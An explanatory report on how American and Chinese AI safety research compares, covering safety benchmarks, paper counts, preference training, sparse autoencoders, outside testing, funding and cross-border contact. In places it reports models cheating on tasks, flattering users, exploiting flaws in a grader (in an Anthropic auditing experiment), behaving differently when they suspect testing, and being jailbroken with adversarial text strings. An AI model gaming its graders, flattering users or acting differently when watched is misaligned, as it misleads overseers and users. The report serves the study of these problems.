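One solution is to compare a model's safety score with those of similarly capable models. Suppose models usually gain half a point on a safety test for every extra point of capability. If a new model is 20 points more capable than the last one and scores 12 points higher on safety, capability would account for 10 of those 12 points, leaving 2 to attribute to better safety methods.

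Researchers can also test how models tend to behave rather than what they know. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new benchmark that measures how often models cheat on various tasks. A more capable model won't necessarily score better, since it may find more ways to cheat.

Scoring each danger separately is more informative than averaging the scores. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. In May 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while protection against loss of control was not, according to its *AI Safety in China*. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes to the tests may explain part of the rise.

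### Counting safety papers

A keyword search is a poor way to find safety papers. A search for "AI safety" misses a paper on how neural networks store concepts if the phrase doesn't appear in it, and picks up papers on using AI to prevent factory accidents. In Chinese, the word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a search also finds ordinary cybersecurity research.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, trained a machine-learning model to recognise papers that fit a broad definition of safety. ETO's *AI safety* contains the latest figures.

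| AI safety papers, 2019–2024 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Share of the world total | 21% | 12% |
| Growth over the period | 66% | 365% |
| Highly cited papers | 1,643 | 916 |
| Average citations per paper | 48.1 | 35.5 |

About 14% of each country's papers were highly cited, so the United States has more highly cited papers because it publishes more. Tsinghua had 145, the most of any institution, followed by Carnegie Mellon with 126.

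The figures leave out research that was published only in Chinese or that companies kept secret. ETO's earlier article, *Still a drop in the bucket*, warns that the classifier also includes some papers unrelated to safety. It found American authors on 30% of about 45,000 papers from 2018–2023. That is about 13,500 papers, more than ETO now counts for 2019–2024, so its data or methods have probably changed. The drop from 30% to 21% is therefore not evidence of an American decline.

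Universities write most safety papers. Seven of the ten organisations with the most papers are universities, while the ten most productive companies together account for about 3% of the world total. But company papers are cited more. Google's 363 papers averaged about 200 citations each, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon's 646.

More recent figures come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from nine in 2019 (0.3% of the total) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though the 2026 figures do not yet include NeurIPS. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. The survey does not break down the papers by country.

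Concordia AI, which counts only research on the safety of frontier models, found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). By April 2026, the monthly figure was 57, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Single months can be unusual, especially just before a conference deadline, but the increase since 2024 is too large for that to explain. ETO uses a broader definition and counts an average of 94 Chinese papers a month for 2019–2024, so the two counts should not be combined.

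### Learning goals from human behaviour

It is hard to write down exactly what a machine should aim for. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed methods for inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a goal from behaviour. A program that watched a careful driver, for example, might infer that arriving quickly matters but avoiding pedestrians matters more. But many different goals can explain the same behaviour.

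Russell and other Berkeley researchers later treated the problem as a game in which a person and a machine both try to achieve the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. A machine that is unsure of the goal has a reason to ask questions and let the person switch it off. This work influenced how researchers think about control, but companies trained their chatbots with a simpler method.

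In 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin let people train programs to play simple games by rewarding the programs directly. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind instead asked people to choose the better of two short video clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. OpenAI then applied the method to language models.

In 2022, OpenAI reported that its InstructGPT models made up facts in 21% of answers on certain tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, they produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. But they were not significantly less biased. People also preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 with over 100 times as many parameters. Direct preference optimisation, the Stanford method described earlier, later simplified training on human preferences.

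Training on people's preferences can also make a model less safe. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is correct, which may help explain Ren and colleagues' result for sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

At Peking University, Yang Yaodong's group tried to stop helpfulness and safety from getting mixed up. Its Safe RLHF method (2023) asks people to judge the two separately and trains the model on both:

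Training goal = average helpfulness − λ × average harmfulness

The weight λ increases while the model's harmfulness is above a set limit and decreases once it falls below that limit. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53% to about 2.5%. This is a clear improvement by university researchers, although they measured it on a small model with their own test. It is unclear how many companies have used the method.

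### Reading a network's concepts

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a network's activity hard to interpret. A sparse dictionary is meant to break this activity down into separate concepts.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field at Cornell University developed the basic idea in 1996 to study vision. They found that a computer could rebuild small pieces of photographs by adding together a few patterns from a large collection, and that the best patterns looked like edges. Applied to a language model, the method rebuilds the list of numbers inside the network in the same way:

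Activity ≈ baseline + strength₁ × concept₁ + strength₂ × concept₂ + …

A second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns the concepts by minimising two things at once:

Error in the rebuilt activity + λ × sum of the strengths

The second term keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few concepts are active at a time. The dictionary loses information if λ is too high, and too many concepts are active for a person to understand if it is too low.

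In 2023, two teams, one made up largely of independent researchers and the other at Anthropic, used sparse autoencoders to find understandable concepts in small language models. A year later, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and others related to deception and dangerous code. The original idea came from a university, but companies had the models and chips to apply it at this scale.

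It is less certain that the method makes models safer. In early 2025, Stanford researchers found that telling a model what to do controlled its behaviour better than adjusting such features. Google DeepMind found that simpler methods were better at detecting harmful requests, and gave its work on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

The most encouraging result came from an Anthropic experiment in 2025. The company secretly trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong. Three teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other tools. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. Anthropic later used features from sparse autoencoders to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. When it suppressed features linked to the model's suspicion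 that it was being tested, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This finding helped Anthropic interpret its safety tests but did not itself make the model safer.

### Testing models from outside

The clearest evidence that academic testing improves products predates chatbots. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for identifying a person's sex from a photograph. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. After the results became public, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested the companies' new versions, along with programs from two companies not included in the first test.

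| Error rate for darker-skinned women | First test | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (US) | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (China) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM (US) | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon (US) | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos (US) | Not tested | 22.5% |

The companies might have improved their programs anyway, but in that case Amazon and Kairos would probably have improved too. The comparison is much better evidence than a citation count, and it shows that an American university's test could improve a Chinese company's product. But a general chatbot is much harder to test than a program with one narrow task.

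In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and other institutions found strings of apparently meaningless text that made open-weight models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on closed models, whose weights the researchers could not access. They warned the companies before publishing, and the companies blocked the published strings, but this does little to stop new ones.

Companies have since developed stronger defences. In early 2025, Anthropic tested filters that check both the user's request and the model's answer. The filters reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but used 24% more compute. In a public contest that followed, four people still got past all eight levels of a protected model. Academic attacks helped show that the problem was serious, but Anthropic designed and paid for this defence.

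### Company experiments on unreleased training methods

Companies can test a safety method on their own models and use it in the next model. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, which describes experiments with older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people on moral dilemmas, the model itself almost stopped behaving badly in a test with fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act.

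Training on examples that resembled the test also raised the model's score, but the model did no better in separate audits. This weakness differs from the one Ren and colleagues found, because the score rose without the model becoming more capable or safer in general. A research group that reports only one test would miss this weakness.

A university group could test the same training on an open-weight model to see whether it works outside Anthropic. But only Anthropic can test it on its newest Claude and decide whether to use it. This makes it easier to connect a company's research with a safer product, even when its ideas are no better than a university's.

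### Who pays for safety research in the United States

US safety researchers get money from the government, philanthropists and companies. In 2023, NSF awarded $10.9 million in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it ran with help from the foundation Open Philanthropy. That was about 1% of the annual budget of NSF's computing directorate. Ordinary NSF grants also support safety research, so NSF's total spending on it is higher.

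Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, is by far the most visible private funder. At the three machine-learning conferences, 120 safety papers acknowledged its support, compared with ten for the next philanthropic fund. In 2016 it gave $5.6 million to start Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell leads. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 safety projects in 2025.

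Dependence on one large funder is risky, because its staff's opinions can decide which topics receive money. But most safety research no longer comes from this community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the conferences had links to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. The other authors presumably relied mostly on ordinary university money and general research grants, so the fall in NSF grants may affect safety research more than changes in philanthropy do.

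### Safety research institutions in China

Universities are even more prominent in Chinese safety research. Of the 28 key research groups Concordia AI identified in July 2026, 20 were at universities. These include Yang's group at Peking University and teams at Tsinghua, where Huang Minlie's group has built widely used tests of Chinese chatbots. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one in ten of the papers Concordia AI counted. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs a national group on safety standards, according to *AI Safety in China #26* (2026).

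China also has a body to represent its experts abroad, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Leading institutions launched it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to years of work by a small group of well-connected experts, including the former diplomat Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua. The association brings existing institutions together and does not have a large laboratory of its own. In July 2025, it hosted the first main session on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*).

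Independent researchers in China have far fewer funding options than those in the United States. Nick Corvino, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, described their funding as "basically no money". EconoTimes found no figures to confirm this. Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but the statistics do not list AI safety separately. Foreign charities cannot easily make up the shortfall, because they must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner.

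Chinese companies seem to have small safety teams. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) estimates that the main AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. CMLKevin and Sun know employees at several companies, but they are also raising money for a service that would do some of this work. In October 2026, ByteDance's AI research team announced a department for alignment and preparedness, the first at a leading Chinese AI laboratory, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026).

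### Freedom to criticise and access to models

Professors can publish results that would embarrass an AI company, while the company's own staff need permission. Ren and colleagues, from a non-profit and several universities, criticised Google DeepMind by name for presenting one bias test as a safety measure, although the test's scores had a 77% correlation with capability. The Stanford study of sparse dictionaries cast doubt on a method that companies had invested in heavily.

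University researchers are not completely free to criticise companies, however. Many hope to work for the companies they study, or depend on them for money, chips or access. Chinese researchers must also avoid political subjects, a constraint that purely technical critics of companies elsewhere can ignore. Non-profit organisations, government institutes and competitors can also criticise companies. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and nearly agreed to do so again in 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.

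The opposing argument is that universities can no longer study the most important problems because they lack the models. Anthropic's experiment with the four teams supports this, but it was a single experiment, and the team that failed might have succeeded with more time. Some topics are also rare in academic research. Only nine of the 2,328 conference papers were about control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to. But much control research appears in reports and blog posts instead.

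Open-weight models considerably weaken the argument about access, and some developers share more than the model itself. Xiaomi published some of the tasks it uses to train models by reinforcement learning. CMLKevin and Sun report that two-thirds of these tasks leaked information through the code's change history, so a model could learn to look up the solution instead of solving the problem. Outsiders found this flaw only because Xiaomi had published the tasks.

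Universities are well placed to invent methods, try them on open-weight models and check whether a test measures what companies say it measures, but poorly placed to judge whether a closed model is safe to release, because that depends on how the company trained it and which safeguards it uses.

### How outside researchers get access

Several schemes give researchers more access than ordinary customers have.

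| Kind of access | What researchers can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Free use of a company's model | Test its answers and safeguards | They cannot look inside, and the company can close their account |
| Open-weight model | Examine and retrain it | The training data is usually secret |
| Shared machine with an open-weight model | Examine a model too large for their own chips | They can use only the models it offers |
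| Agreement with a company | Study unreleased models or internal information | The company may control what they publish |

OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside researchers free use of their models. In 2024, NSF provided $9 million for a shared machine, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University in Boston. Researchers send it experiments and get back measurements of a large open-weight model's internal workings. Closer agreements, such as METR's with Anthropic, are rarer.

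Testing safeguards can also break a company's rules, because researchers have to ask a model for things the company forbids. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and other supporters signed an open letter asking companies to protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account closures. This protection would cost companies much less than giving access to unreleased models, and it would help small university groups most.

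China has many strong open-weight models that outsiders can study, but its official testing depends on companies' cooperation. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, invites companies to register for its safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Companies that expect to do badly have good reason not to register.

### Contact between American and Chinese safety researchers

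American and Chinese AI researchers have long worked with and cited each other less often than expected by chance. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) found this by comparing three decades of publications with randomly rearranged links between countries. The study covers all AI research, so the pattern may not hold for safety researchers.

Researchers maintain some contact through regular meetings. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior scientists including Yao, Russell and Yoshua Bengio. In July 2026, Bengio and the American sociologist Alondra Nelson joined Zhou and Xue at Concordia AI's safety forum in Shanghai. Concordia AI and researchers at US institutions also contributed to the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, which does not necessarily represent any government's views.

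In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also created a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and planned its next meeting for November, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After meeting President Xi in September, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's account of the meeting gave few details, according to jacquesthibs' *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

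Diplomats who agree to report incidents need scientists to decide how to detect and measure them. Zhou has suggested that countries could recognise each other's safety evaluations. Laboratories in Shanghai and California could begin by running the same test on the same open-weight model. If they got different results, they would learn that the test was unreliable before either government depended on it.

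Sharing safety research carries some risk. A test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon may reveal which steps are hardest, and a paper on preventing attacks usually has to describe the attacks. Methods for training models to be honest, or for finding hidden goals, are safer to share. The two countries' science agreement does not cover AI, so even on these safer subjects, researchers who want to work together have to rely on universities, conferences and private organisations.
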